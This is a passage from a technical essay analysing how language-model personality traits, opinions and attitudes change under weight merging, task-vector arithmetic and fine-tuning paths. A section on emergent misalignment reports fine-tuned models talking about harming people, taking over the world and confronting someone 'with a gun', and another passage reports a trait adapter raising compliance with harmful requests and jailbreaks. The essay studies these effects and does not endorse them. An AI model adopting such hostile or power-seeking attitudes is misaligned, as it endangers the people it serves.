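| Plain average | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| TIES | 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DARE, then average | 6 | 2 | −3 | 1 |

The two vectors agree about the first weight and disagree about the third, where the plain average nearly cancels them.

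Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models*, describe TIES in three steps. TIES first trims each vector to its largest entries. Keeping half the entries leaves (6, 0, 4, 0) and (5, 0, −3, 0). Next it chooses a sign for each weight. The third weight gets a plus because 4 outweighs −3, so TIES deletes the −3 and the second vector's change to that weight is lost. Finally, it adds the remaining entries and divides by the number of models, which gives 5.5 for the first weight and 2 for the third. Dividing by the number of surviving entries would give 4 for the third weight.

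Choosing signs can also make a merged weight jump. This can happen if a program multiplies each vector by its coefficient before choosing signs. When the first vector's coefficient falls below three quarters, its entry for the third weight falls below 3, the chosen sign flips, and the merged weight goes from about 1.5 to −1.5. A jump in an attitude score at that point would not be evidence of how the network stores the attitude. Hitit and colleagues' formula applies the coefficients after choosing signs, so this jump can't happen.

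DARE deletes each entry of a vector independently with probability p and divides the entries it keeps by 1 − p. In the table, p is one half. The random draw kept weights 1 and 4 of the first vector, which became (12, 0, 0, 2), and weights 2 and 3 of the second, which became (0, 4, −6, 0). The result is very different from the plain average, but the mean result over many draws matches it, since a 6 becomes 12 half the time and 0 the other half.

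With billions of weights, the chance effects mostly cancel, so to first order DARE should leave every attitude score about where plain merging would. At p = ½, DARE doubles the squared length of each vector but leaves the dot product of two vectors the same on average, so the cosine between them halves. The cosine falls because DARE adds random noise to the vectors, not because it removes anything they share.

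### Five traits in one model

In the best-known test of combination, Sun and colleagues merged vectors for five traits and correlated the strength requested for each trait with the score obtained. The correlation had been above 0.9 for single vectors.

| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Mean, questionnaire | Mean, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
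| Plain addition | 0.548 | 0.694 | 0.686 | 0.525 | 0.420 | 0.575 | 0.180 |
| Addition with DARE | 0.547 | 0.772 | 0.712 | 0.641 | 0.560 | 0.646 | 0.304 |
| TIES | 0.515 | 0.703 | 0.678 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.577 | 0.209 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.558 | 0.730 | 0.699 | 0.593 | 0.535 | 0.623 | 0.282 |
| Adjusting neurons | 0.729 | 0.302 | 0.487 | 0.691 | −0.065 | 0.429 | 0.209 |
| Prompting | 0.536 | 0.877 | 0.962 | 0.910 | 0.883 | 0.834 | 0.289 |

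The last column counts vocabulary features in each model's description of itself. Sun and colleagues attribute the fall from 0.9 to 0.575 to interference between overlapping vectors, which had cosine similarities above 0.3.

The fall in correlation is a poor measure of interference, however, because the coefficients went up to 2.0 for single vectors but only 0.4 in the merges. A narrower range weakens a correlation even when the vectors work as before. If every trait responded linearly with constant noise, a correlation of 0.9 over the wide range would shrink to about 0.70 over the narrow one, or to 0.43 if the original figure pooled each trait's high and low vectors. The observed 0.575 lies between these values, so much or possibly all of the drop could have occurred without any interaction between the vectors. The comparison with prompting has a similar flaw, because the prompts described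 each trait at strengths up to "very", while the merges used at most 40 per cent of each vector.

Agreeableness gives a better hint of real disturbance. On its own, it had the widest range of the five traits, with 3.36 points between the fully trained high and low models. But in the plain merges its correlation was 0.525, well below the 0.686 for extraversion, whose two models were 2.53 points apart. Something about the other four vectors, or about small steps along this one, seems to weaken the correlation.

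Even this doesn't prove an interaction. If the high-neuroticism vector lowers agreeableness by the same amount whatever else is in the merge, the effects are additive, but the agreeableness scores still spread out and correlate less with the agreeableness coefficient. The correlations can't distinguish this from an interaction, but the models' individual scores could, because the 32 combinations of high and low vectors form a complete factorial design. For any pair of traits, eight of the models at each coefficient are high on both, eight are low on both, and sixteen are mixed. If the effects are additive, the sixteen matched models have the same average score as the sixteen mixed ones, and any difference is an interaction.

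In the table, DARE raised the questionnaire correlation for four of the five traits and the vocabulary correlation for all five, so the improvement is probably not luck. DARE leaves the vectors' average contribution to every weight unchanged, so a score that responded linearly to the weights would have stayed almost the same. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced interference between parameters, which is plausible only if the response is nonlinear.

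### What adds up first

In a five-way merge, whatever all the vectors share piles up faster than any one trait. Write each vector as s + dᵢ, where s is the shared component and dᵢ is particular to the trait. Then

α Σ(s + dᵢ) = 5αs + α(d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅)

At α = 0.4, each trait is at two fifths of its trained strength, but the shared habit of conversing like a person with a temperament is at twice its trained strength. A single vector would produce that much of the shared habit only at α = 2, which would also double the strength of its own trait.

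This may be why the merges followed instructions less well once their five coefficients summed to more than 2. A merge contains s multiplied by the sum of the coefficients, and the single-vector experiments never took that multiple above 2. The length of the step is an unlikely cause, because scaling a single vector to twice its length did no harm. Five vectors at 0.4 move the model only about 1.3 vector lengths, if they are equally long and have cosines of 0.3 with each other. Adding half the difference between each pair of opposite vectors would keep s from building up.

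*Persona Cartography* found a similar limit with better-separated adapters. Baines and colleagues combined five adapters, one for each trait, at random scales and tested the model on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Accuracy usually held until the scales summed to about 2. Losses became much more likely after that, though they depended on which adapters were involved. When the team scaled one trait at a time, larger models lost far less accuracy than small ones, so they may also tolerate bigger mixtures.

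### Targeted and untargeted traits

The same study provides the clearest evidence on combining two traits. Baines and colleagues combined a conscientiousness suppressor with an extraversion amplifier on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a language model to score the resulting text on all five traits. Conscientiousness scored close to its level with the suppressor alone, and extraversion close to its level with the amplifier alone. The other three traits stayed broadly similar but were harder to predict. In another experiment, they varied openness and neuroticism amplifiers together, including negative coefficients, and each trait changed with its own coefficient fairly independently of the other.

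It makes sense that targeted traits are easier to predict, because training gives them a large slope and a modest interaction is then a small fraction of the total. An untargeted trait has a small slope from each vector, so an interaction of the same size can outweigh it. This is a problem for attitudes, because people rarely think to check the untargeted ones.

Even one adapter can change such attitudes. Suppressing agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests, and the control adapter changed how often it apologised for correct answers. If the training recipe caused the change in apologies, every trait adapter would include that change, and merging two would apply it twice. Adding up the adapters' separate effects would predict this correctly, since each effect already includes the change once. The effects could therefore be additive even though the merged model had an unintended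 change in how often it apologised.

Some interactions are useful. Baines and colleagues tested adapters on jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful) and on harmless requests that resemble them. Amplifying agreeableness reduced compliance with jailbreaks but also made the model refuse harmless requests. Amplifying conscientiousness hardly affected those refusals. A mixture of the two, with adjusted coefficients, reduced compliance with jailbreaks while causing little extra refusal of harmless requests. If the effects were additive, the mixture should have refused about as many harmless requests as the agreeableness adapter did. The adjusted coefficients could explain part of this difference, because a smaller agreeableness coefficient would by itself cause fewer refusals.

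### Five styles of writing

Averages are gentler than sums, and the multi-attribute experiment by Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis used averages. For each of their five attributes they chose a point between the two opposite adapters, then took a weighted average of the five results:

θ₀ + Σ λᵢ[αᵢτᵢ⁺ + (1 − αᵢ)τᵢ⁻]

Here αᵢ sets the position between the two extremes of attribute i, such as rude and polite, and λᵢ sets how much that attribute counts. The λ values add up to 1, so raising one leaves less for the others.

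Raising one αᵢ raised that attribute's score and left the other four fairly constant. Raising λᵢ strengthened both the intended effect and the side effects, but the side effects stayed comparatively small. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis then blended the positive, polite and simple models in every proportion, and each score rose evenly as its model's weight increased. They call the lack of entanglement surprising, but the set-up made this result more likely, because most of the adapters were nearly perpendicular and each has only a fifth of the weight in an even mixture of five.

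Humour and formality were less independent of the other attitudes. When the experimenters blended the humorous, formal and simple models, the humour and formality scores were also high near some of the other models, and the blends between them produced the most neutral text. Formality behaved the same way in a blend of positive, polite and formal models. This interference appeared only when the related model's share rose above roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

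Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis attribute this to correlated attributes, suggesting for instance that politer text might always be more formal. Correlation can explain why a polite model scores high for formality, but not why a blend of a polite model and a formal one scores lower than both. If the log-odds of formality were linear in the weights, a half-and-half blend of two formal-sounding models would sound about as formal as they do. The lower score therefore requires an interaction between the two adapters' weight changes. The earlier toy calculation showed the same dip, when two models computed the same answer in different ways and their average no longer produced it. Perhaps the polite and formal adapters also produce formal-sounding text in different ways. This explanation fits the humour adapters less well, because they were the least perpendicular to the rest, particularly to the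 politeness ones, and overlapping vectors ought to reinforce each other.

### Measuring the interaction directly

None of these experiments reports the interaction term itself, but *Additivity of the Big Five steering axes* does. These unpublished notes come from the project that trained 134 trait adapters on Qwen3.5-4B. The experimenters made ten mixtures of the Big Five axes, eight by adding axes and two by subtracting one from another. They ran each mixture at four strengths on 24 prompts and had a language model score the answers on five scales. They then compared each mixture's shift in all five scores with the sum of the shifts its axes had caused separately.

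The table gives the size of the deviation divided by the size of the predicted shift. A value of 0 means perfect additivity, and a value of 1 means the deviation is as large as the predicted shift. A strength of 2 equals the length of one adapter, according to *Behaviour*, another page from the project.

| Mixture | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion + agreeableness | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
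| Extraversion + conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Extraversion + emotional stability | 0.53 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Extraversion + intellect | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Agreeableness + conscientiousness | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.84 | 0.58 |
| Agreeableness + emotional stability | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness + emotional stability | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Extraversion + agreeableness + intellect | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
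| Extraversion − conscientiousness | 1.46 | 1.18 | 0.55 | 1.21 |
| Agreeableness − intellect | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The median was 0.53. The median deviation was 0.78 points on the judge's scales, about two and a half times the judge's measurement error of 0.32. According to the notes, this result failed a preregistered test, and the coordinates don't compose.

That verdict is probably too harsh. An interaction grows with the square of the strength, while the predicted shift grows in proportion to the strength, so the ratio between them should roughly double from strength 1 to strength 2. Instead, the measured ratio is smaller at strength 2 in 15 of 20 comparisons, and its median falls from 0.60 to 0.51. A fixed amount of measurement error would produce a fall, because it is a larger fraction of a smaller predicted shift. The deviation also contains more error than a single score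 does, because it combines the scores of the mixture and of at least two separate axes. If their errors are independent, they would total about 0.55, so a deviation of 0.78 is weaker evidence of an interaction than it seems when compared with the single-score error of 0.32.

The scaling of the mixtures may also have distorted the measured deviations. The experimenters shrank each mixture so that its coefficients had the same overall length as a single axis, so a two-way mixture contains only 71 per cent of each axis. A perfectly linear model would then shift by 71 per cent of the plain sum. If the analysis used the plain sum as its prediction, as the formula in the notes implies, even that model would show a deviation of 0.29. The notes don't mention a correction.

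The strongest case for an interaction is extraversion minus conscientiousness, where the error exceeded the predicted shift at three of the four strengths. *Behaviour* generalises from this case that reinforcing mixtures compose and opposing ones don't, but the other subtracted mixture behaved much like the added ones, as described in the additivity notes. The large relative error could also arise because the predicted shift is small. If two axes push some of the same scores the same way, subtracting one from the other cancels much of the shift, so even a modest error is large by comparison.

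These results conflict less with *Persona Cartography* than they seem to. Baines and colleagues judged each targeted trait separately and found it near its expected value. The Qwen test judges all five scales together, so a mixture could move its two targets exactly as predicted and still fail because of the other three. Some Qwen directions are also much more selective than others. *Behaviour* measures this for five related directions from a factor analysis by dividing the change in the most affected score by the average change in the other four. The ratio is 10.1 for warmth, between 2.8 and 4.4 for competence, arousal and imagination, and 1.1 for fearful withdrawal, which moves all five scores about equally. Adding fearful withdrawal to a mixture should therefore shift the rest of the personality too, whether or not the directions combine additively.

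Although the attitudes didn't add up, similar mixtures tended to produce similar personalities. The project also tested 72 evenly spread directions in the space of three principal components, and the angle between two directions predicted how differently the resulting models scored, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The researchers have since replaced the set of axes used in that experiment.

Two methods of inducing the same trait can also have a combined effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* compares the internal activity of models given a trait description in the prompt, a trait adapter, or both. With the shift from the prompt alone set to 1.00, the adapter alone shifted the activity by 0.70 and the two together by 1.18, less than their sum of 1.70. Similar diminishing returns may limit how much overlapping attitude vectors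 can reinforce each other in a merge.

### Soups of preferences

Researchers averaged models with different values before they averaged models with different personalities. Two papers from 2023, Rewarded Soups by Ramé and colleagues and Personalized Soups by Jang and colleagues, address the problem that people want different things from a model, such as short answers or thorough ones. Training a separate model for every blend of preferences would take far too much compute, so both papers fine-tune one model for each preference and then average the weights in proportions that suit the user.

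The aim, in the terms of Rewarded Soups, is to approach Pareto optimality, the state in which no other model would do better on one preference without doing worse on another. A short calculation shows why averaging might get close. Suppose the first preference has a reward that peaks at the first model and falls off quadratically towards the second:

R₁(α) = R_max − Dα²

where D is the loss at the second model. Halfway between the models, only a quarter of D is lost. If the second reward behaves in the same way from the other end, the midpoint keeps three quarters of both gains, which is better than the half-and-half compromise a straight line would give.

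This depends on the rewards peaking at the trained models, and stated attitudes don't have to peak there. A soup of preferences can therefore be a good compromise for its users even if none of its attitudes changes linearly.

Later merging research has mostly tested abilities, at a much larger scale. Hitit and colleagues collected twelve fine-tuned versions, published by other people, of each of four Llama and Qwen models. For each model, they merged random groups of two to twelve versions and tested the results on sixteen standard benchmarks. Only one of the six merging methods, plain addition of task vectors, reliably improved on the original model, and its average gain was below one per cent. For the smallest Llama, one in five merges of two models beat the original, and every merge of six or more did, even though fewer than half of the fine-tuned versions beat it individually.

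TIES got worse as the number of models grew. With twelve, its average score had fallen by 4.3 per cent and none of its merges beat the original model. Hitit and colleagues suspect that TIES moves the weights too far from the starting model. That is hard to reconcile with their formulas, in which TIES divides by the number of models and plain addition doesn't. The trimming may matter more, because they kept only the largest tenth of each vector. In the personality merges, TIES with a different trimming rate neither helped nor hurt, so a method's results on one kind of merge are evidently a poor predictor of its results on another.

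### The opinions of public merges

Merged models are common in public collections, and Song and Zheng note that some have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Each is built from parent models whose answers express opinions, and many people use merged models without knowing what went into them. It is unclear whether anyone has compared the political or moral opinions of public merges with those of their parents. The sixteen benchmarks in Hitit and colleagues' study test knowledge and reasoning. The closest to a test of opinion is TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions.

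A researcher could make this comparison with little effort by giving the same questionnaire to the original model, each parent and the merge. If effects are additive and response curves are straight, a merge that is a plain average of its parents should score the average of their scores. Merges made with TIES or DARE would need a separate analysis, as would merges that have lost ability.

According to the first-order argument, when twelve models are averaged, an opinion they all learned in fine-tuning should keep its full strength, while an opinion only one of them learned should keep a twelfth of its effect. Zaman and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT, where merging preserved the shortcuts that models shared and weakened the others. If opinions behave the same way, publicly released merged models should express weaker opinions than their parents on questions where the parents disagree,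 but no weaker on other questions.

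## Sudden change in training and gradual change along a straight line

Each training step follows the gradient at that moment, so the path through weight space from the starting checkpoint to the finished one can bend. Several researchers have seen attitudes change abruptly along this path, within a small fraction of the training steps. The same two checkpoints can still have a smooth response curve between them, because that curve is measured along the straight line connecting them.

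### Two paths between the same checkpoints

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and training takes it from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Training raises x from 0 to 1 over the first 90 per cent of its steps, then does the same to y over the last 10 per cent. Along the straight line between the same two models, both weights rise together, so x = y = α.

Now give the model two attitudes. The log-odds that it sounds hostile are

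−3 + 6y

and the log-odds that it sounds boastful are

−3 + 6x − 20y(1 − x)

The last term is an interaction between the two weights. It is zero all along the training route, because either y is still 0 or x has already reached 1, but it isn't zero in the middle of the straight line.

| Chance of sounding | Start, % | One quarter, % | Halfway, % | Three quarters, % | End, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
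| Hostile, by share of training steps | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95 |
| Hostile, by α on the straight line | 5 | 18 | 50 | 82 | 95 |
| Boastful, by share of training steps | 5 | 21 | 58 | 88 | 95 |
| Boastful, by α on the straight line | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 95 |

Hostility jumps near the end of training but rises gradually along the straight line between the starting and final weights. Boastfulness shows the reverse pattern, with a gradual rise in training and a jump near the end of the line. Both attitudes are smooth functions of the weights, and both paths connect the same two models, but measuring an attitude along one path doesn't show how it changes along the other.

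Part of the jump in hostility is a matter of speed, since training covers the whole range of y in a tenth of its steps. Plotted against the distance travelled, the same rise would take up half the route. A fairer comparison replaces the step count with a position. If θ_t is a checkpoint saved partway through training, the nearest point on the straight line has the coefficient

α_t = (θ_t − θ₀)·τ / |τ|²

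where τ is the task vector of the finished model. Any difference in attitude between the checkpoint θ_t and the model θ₀ + α_tτ must come from the bend in the route. In the example, the checkpoint at (1, 0) is nearest to the midpoint of the line. The checkpoint sounds hostile 5 per cent of the time and the midpoint model 50 per cent.

### A turn in the training route

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of an attitude that seems to appear suddenly. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned to write insecure code, talked about harming people and taking over the world when asked unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3.1, which was asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it wrote that it would end the friendship,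 whereas after training on insecure code it wrote that it would "track them down and confront them with a gun".

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Turner and colleagues, reported a sharp transition partway through this kind of training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, and managed to produce the effect with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter in one of the model's 48 layers. Between 9.5 and 21.5 per cent of the resulting model's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, depending on the dataset. At rank 1, an adapter's two factors are single vectors, b and a, so its update is

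ΔW = cbaᵀ

The adapter adds a multiple of b to the model's internal activity at every token, and a determines the multiple. Because there is only one b, the direction of training is easy to track.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, describe how to detect a turn. At each training step t, take the vector as it was five steps earlier and as it will be five steps later, subtract the current vector from both, and compute

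cos(b_{t−5} − b_t, b_{t+5} − b_t)

If training moves b in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1. Turner and colleagues found that b turned sharply and the size of the gradient spiked at about the time misalignment appeared.

A turn like this can't appear on the straight line from the original model to the finished one. Every model on that line has the finished adapter's update multiplied by α, which changes the strength of the update but keeps b in its final direction. The response curve along the line could therefore be gradual even if b turned sharply during training.

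Rescaling saved adapters can separate the effect of the turn from the effect of distance. A researcher can take an adapter saved before the turn and scale it up to the length of the finished one. If the scaled adapter causes no hostility, the change of direction must have mattered. If it does cause hostility, training was already moving in a direction that produces hostility but hadn't gone far enough.

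The direction of b does not simply turn towards one that represents misalignment inside the network. In a companion study, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a misalignment direction for each layer of a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B by taking the difference between its average activity during misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model's activity made up to half of its answers misaligned. In a model trained on extreme sports, removing a direction found using medical advice cut misaligned answers from 20.2 to 4.5 per cent.

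Yet the b vector of a rank-1 adapter had a cosine of only 0.04 with the main misalignment direction at the same layer. Two random vectors with as many dimensions as this model's activations would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.014, so the overlap is larger than chance but tiny. The two vectors' effects on later layers were much more alike, with a cosine of up to 0.42, so very different changes at one layer can evidently have similar effects on later ones. The attitude may have a recognisable direction in the model's activations without requiring any particular direction in its weights. If so, there is no reason to expect every training run to make the same turn.

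Rao and colleagues' results fit this. They trained rank-1 and rank-32 adapters on risky financial advice, then safe financial advice, then risky advice again, and also in the reverse order. Misalignment rose quickly when the risky advice began. In the first phase of one rank-1 run, the local cosine also spiked around step 200. The later phases had no comparable spike, only oscillations that looked much the same whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

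Rao and colleagues conclude that the turn isn't a reliable sign of misalignment. The evidence from their later phases supports this, but their evidence about the first phase is weaker. To show that the spike at step 200 didn't coincide with a change in behaviour, they compare the rank-1 adapter's direction with misalignment scores from the rank-32 model, which may have developed differently during training.

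Rao and colleagues also found that one apparently sudden change of attitude was mostly due to the length of the training answers. Just 40 examples of safe advice, with much longer answers than the risky examples, seemed to realign the misaligned model, and more risky advice then failed to misalign it again. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and the model became misaligned again when they resumed the risky training. An abrupt change in an attitude score during training may therefore come from a change in the format of the training text, much as a shared component can distort the result of subtracting a task vector.

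### Skill first, hostility later

The order in which a model learns things can also make an attitude appear suddenly. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned twelve open models on either insecure or secure code for about 40 steps. They saved checkpoints and had each one complete 240 sentences three times. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Any fine-tuning can lower alignment somewhat, so the difference between the insecure and secure versions' scores isolates the effect of insecure code.

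In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply, to about 3 points by the end. By step 8, the model had already acquired 93 per cent of the skill of writing insecure code. Seven runs of five models ended with significant misalignment. Their last checkpoints without significant misalignment came between steps 8 and 36 and had also acquired 93 per cent of the skill, on average.

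These dates are limited evidence that the change was sudden. A checkpoint counted as safe if the insecure model wasn't significantly worse than the secure one, so even a slow decline would become statistically significant at some particular step. The DeepSeek curve looks abrupt, but with about eight checkpoints per run, an instant switch would be hard to distinguish from a steep decline over several steps. The effect also isn't universal, since only two of the twelve models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their runs.

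The order of events matches the two-weight example, with x as the coding skill and y as the hostility. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work by Arnold and Lörch (2025) in which alignment deteriorated only after changes in style and persona had peaked. If training takes this bent route, stopping early can give a model with nearly all of the skill and none of the hostility, whereas scaling the finished adapter down along the straight line to α = 0.93 would probably keep most of both.

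However, the same order could arise without any bend if the skill needs only a short step from the original model and the hostility needs a long one. The results for GPT-4o suggest this. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't save checkpoints of a closed model, so they lowered the learning rate to 3 per cent of its usual value. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance. Lowering the learning rate this far normally moves the weights much less, so most of the skill seems to lie close to the starting model. Scaling down the finished adapter might then remove the hostility before the skill, just as stopping early does. A researcher could test this by reducing α until the hostility disappears and measuring how much skill is left.

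A fixed direction in weight space may be informative even if training doesn't follow a straight line. Schreiber and Goldstein mention a method by Fierro and Roger (2025) that detects emergent misalignment during training from the cosine between the model's weight change and a known misalignment direction. The method doesn't require asking the model any questions, but so far the evidence for it comes only from models with about 7 billion parameters.

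The result of narrow training may also be more predictable than the path training takes. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* varied the learning schedule but never found a better-aligned solution. It also examined models before their narrow training and found that their internal activity while reading a question predicted how aligned the fine-tuned model's answer to that question would be. We would expect this if narrow training mostly brings out tendencies the original model already has, whichever path it takes.

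### Opinions across post-training checkpoints

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed record of how a model's political opinions change during training. It follows Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and continues with preference optimisation, such as DPO, on pairs of better and worse answers.

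Bhatia and colleagues asked each checkpoint 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. The researchers measured how much these probabilities changed over a stage of training. They also measured drift time, the share of the stage's steps before a probability came within the margin of error of its eventual peak or low point.

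Supervised fine-tuning changed opinions early. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Training it on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the average probability of a neutral answer by just 0.01 and of a supportive one by 0.15. The difference reflects the training text, since about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

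A drift time of 0.09 means only that the change was over early in training. The weights may also have moved fastest at the start. If the checkpoint at 9 per cent of the steps was already halfway along the straight line (α_t = 0.5), the change was fairly gradual along that line. Computing α_t from the checkpoints' weights would show whether this happened, and it requires no further training.

Preference optimisation on two popular datasets changed opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, though some of their figures are a little larger than that suggests. On climate change, the probability of support rose by 0.20 with the PPO algorithm and by 0.27 with SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the data, in which the better and worse answers usually take the same position and differ mainly in style.

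In one experiment, researchers wrote pairs of answers that took opposite positions and trained a model to prefer the supportive ones. Support for immigration rose by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, but didn't change with PPO, which penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour. So the size of an opinion change can depend heavily on the training algorithm, even when the data and the starting model are the same.

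Let τ₁ be the weight change from supervised fine-tuning and τ₂ the change from preference optimisation. In training, τ₁ is complete before τ₂ begins. On the straight line from the pretrained model to the finished assistant, the models are

θ₀ + α(τ₁ + τ₂)

and contain equal fractions of both. The midpoint has half of the supervised training and half of the preference training, a combination that never existed during post-training. If supervised fine-tuning sets the model's opinions, a change that took a few hundred steps in training could spread over the entire length of the line.

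Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, give more weight to pretraining. They measured the positions of three model families on eight policy issues and tested one family, OLMo 3, before and after the stages of post-training. The models' positions correlated strongly (0.88) with those in their training data. Most pretrained models already showed this correlation, and it persisted through post-training.

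The results may differ from those in *Value Drifts* because the questions were different. Ceron and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting guides, using 72 versions of each statement. Bhatia and colleagues asked open questions, which allow a neutral reply. A model could learn to answer open questions evenhandedly but still show its old leaning when it has to agree or disagree.

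### From pretrained model to assistant

Companies often release the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of a model but rarely the checkpoints in between. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) therefore used the straight line between the two versions in place of the missing checkpoints. They cite an earlier suggestion that such a line may reproduce the course of training, but they leave the comparison with real training to future work, and the two-weight example shows why that comparison is needed.

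For each of 18 pairs of models, they built intermediate models at every eighth of the way along the line between the two. They tested the models on 21 language tasks, with a few worked examples in each prompt. In 17 of the pairs, at least one intermediate model scored higher than both endpoints. The pretrained Llama-3 8B scored 59.4 and its tuned version 58.3, but the model halfway between them scored 61.9.

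The curve for instruction following had a different shape. AlpacaEval scores were usually highest at or near full tuning, and in many of the larger models they levelled off well before it. Llama-2 70B came within 1 per cent of its full score with five eighths of the tuning. An attitude could plausibly follow either curve. Someone who compared only the two ends of the Llama-3 8B line would conclude that tuning slightly harms its performance on the language tasks, and would miss the larger gain in the middle.

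The line is at least usable, since *Thinking at the Right Size* found no sharp loss barriers on paths of this kind. Baines and colleagues also used it to test whether their personality adapters from *Persona Cartography* depended on the assistant persona that instruction-tuned models already have. They added the adapters to averages of the pretrained and tuned versions:

θ_base + α(θ_inst − θ_base) + τ

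The adapters still worked at α = 0.25, where three quarters of the instruction tuning was gone. This is strong evidence that a trait vector can transfer to other checkpoints, because the cross term between the vector and the missing tuning can't have been large enough to cancel the vector's effect. Results got worse closer to the pretrained model. Baines and colleagues warn that the adapters may have failed there, or the models may have had too little instruction tuning to answer the multiple-choice questionnaires properly.

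The experiment tests what an adapter adds at each point on the line, not the attitudes the intermediate models have without one. The evidence on those attitudes comes from comparing the models at the line's two ends, which suggests what to look for in between.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 sentence openings, many of them political. The pretrained model produced partisan text, some left-leaning and some right-leaning. It continued a sentence about abortion access with "a right, not a privilege" and predicted that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The tuned model described abortion as a complex and sensitive topic and began to list arguments on each side.

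Tam also scored the models' internal activity along an axis that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democrats. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.235 in the pretrained model and 0.07 in the tuned one. Tam cautions that the pretrained model's scores don't necessarily measure partisanship, because the axis came from the tuned model.

If every prompt's score moved in a straight line from one model to the other, the standard deviation at the midpoint would be about 0.15 with the two models' scores perfectly correlated and 0.12 with them uncorrelated. A standard deviation near 0.07 would mean that most of the narrowing happened in the first half of the tuning.

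A study of the path between the two models would also have to explain how the effect of their activations changes. Tam pushed the activations of both the pretrained and the tuned model along directions associated with partisan content. The pretrained model's text became correspondingly partisan, but the tuned model's text stayed balanced. Somewhere on the line between the two models' weights, the same push must stop having this effect, and testing only the endpoints can't show whether the effect fades gradually or stops abruptly.

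Some of Tam's measurements could make a gradual change look abrupt. Her analysis divides the model's activity into thousands of features, five of which correspond to recognisable political content. These five were sometimes active in the pretrained model but were exactly zero in the tuned model on all 84 prompts. The method keeps only the 64 strongest features for each prompt and sets the rest to zero, so a feature that weakened steadily along the line would suddenly drop to zero when it fell out of the top 64.

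*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and tuned models on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and achievement. Instruction tuning shifted the average profile and made a model's answers less varied. The direction of the shift depended on the model family. Tuning moved Qwen models almost directly towards the average human profile. Earlier Llama models moved in a considerably different direction, and Llama 3.1 deviated less than they did.

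Suppose a pretrained model starts at distance D from the human profile, and tuning moves it a distance L at an angle ψ to the direct route. Even if all ten values change in straight lines, its squared distance from the human profile is

D² + α²L² − 2αDL cos ψ

which is smallest at α = (D cos ψ)/L. If that value lies between 0 and 1, a partly tuned model is more typical of people than either end, and the two ends could even be equally far from the human profile. A comparison of the ends would then suggest that tuning made no difference to how human the model's values are.

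OLMo 3 would be a good model for studying both paths because its intermediate checkpoints and post-training data are available. A researcher could compute α_t for each checkpoint, build the model at the same position on the straight line, and ask both models the same political questions. Any difference in their answers would be due to the training path's deviation from the straight line.

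## Does a smooth score mean a smooth attitude?

Almost every response curve for an attitude plots an average. At each coefficient, researchers give the model a questionnaire or have it write hundreds of texts, then reduce the results to one number. Averaging can turn a series of sudden switches into a straight line. It can also give the same score to a model with moderate opinions and a model that alternates between extreme ones.

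### Twenty switches that look like a line

Suppose a questionnaire has twenty agree-or-disagree items about taxation, and a path runs from a model that disagrees with all of them to one that agrees with all of them. Each item flips from certain disagreement to certain agreement at its own threshold, with thresholds at α = 0.025, 0.075, 0.125 and so on up to 0.975. The share of items the model agrees with then rises in steps of 0.05. A researcher who tests the model only at α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on gets scores that fall on a straight line, although none of the model's answers changed gradually.

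Now suppose instead that the probability of agreeing with every item equals α. The expected score is the same at all the tested coefficients. In both cases the plotted score is

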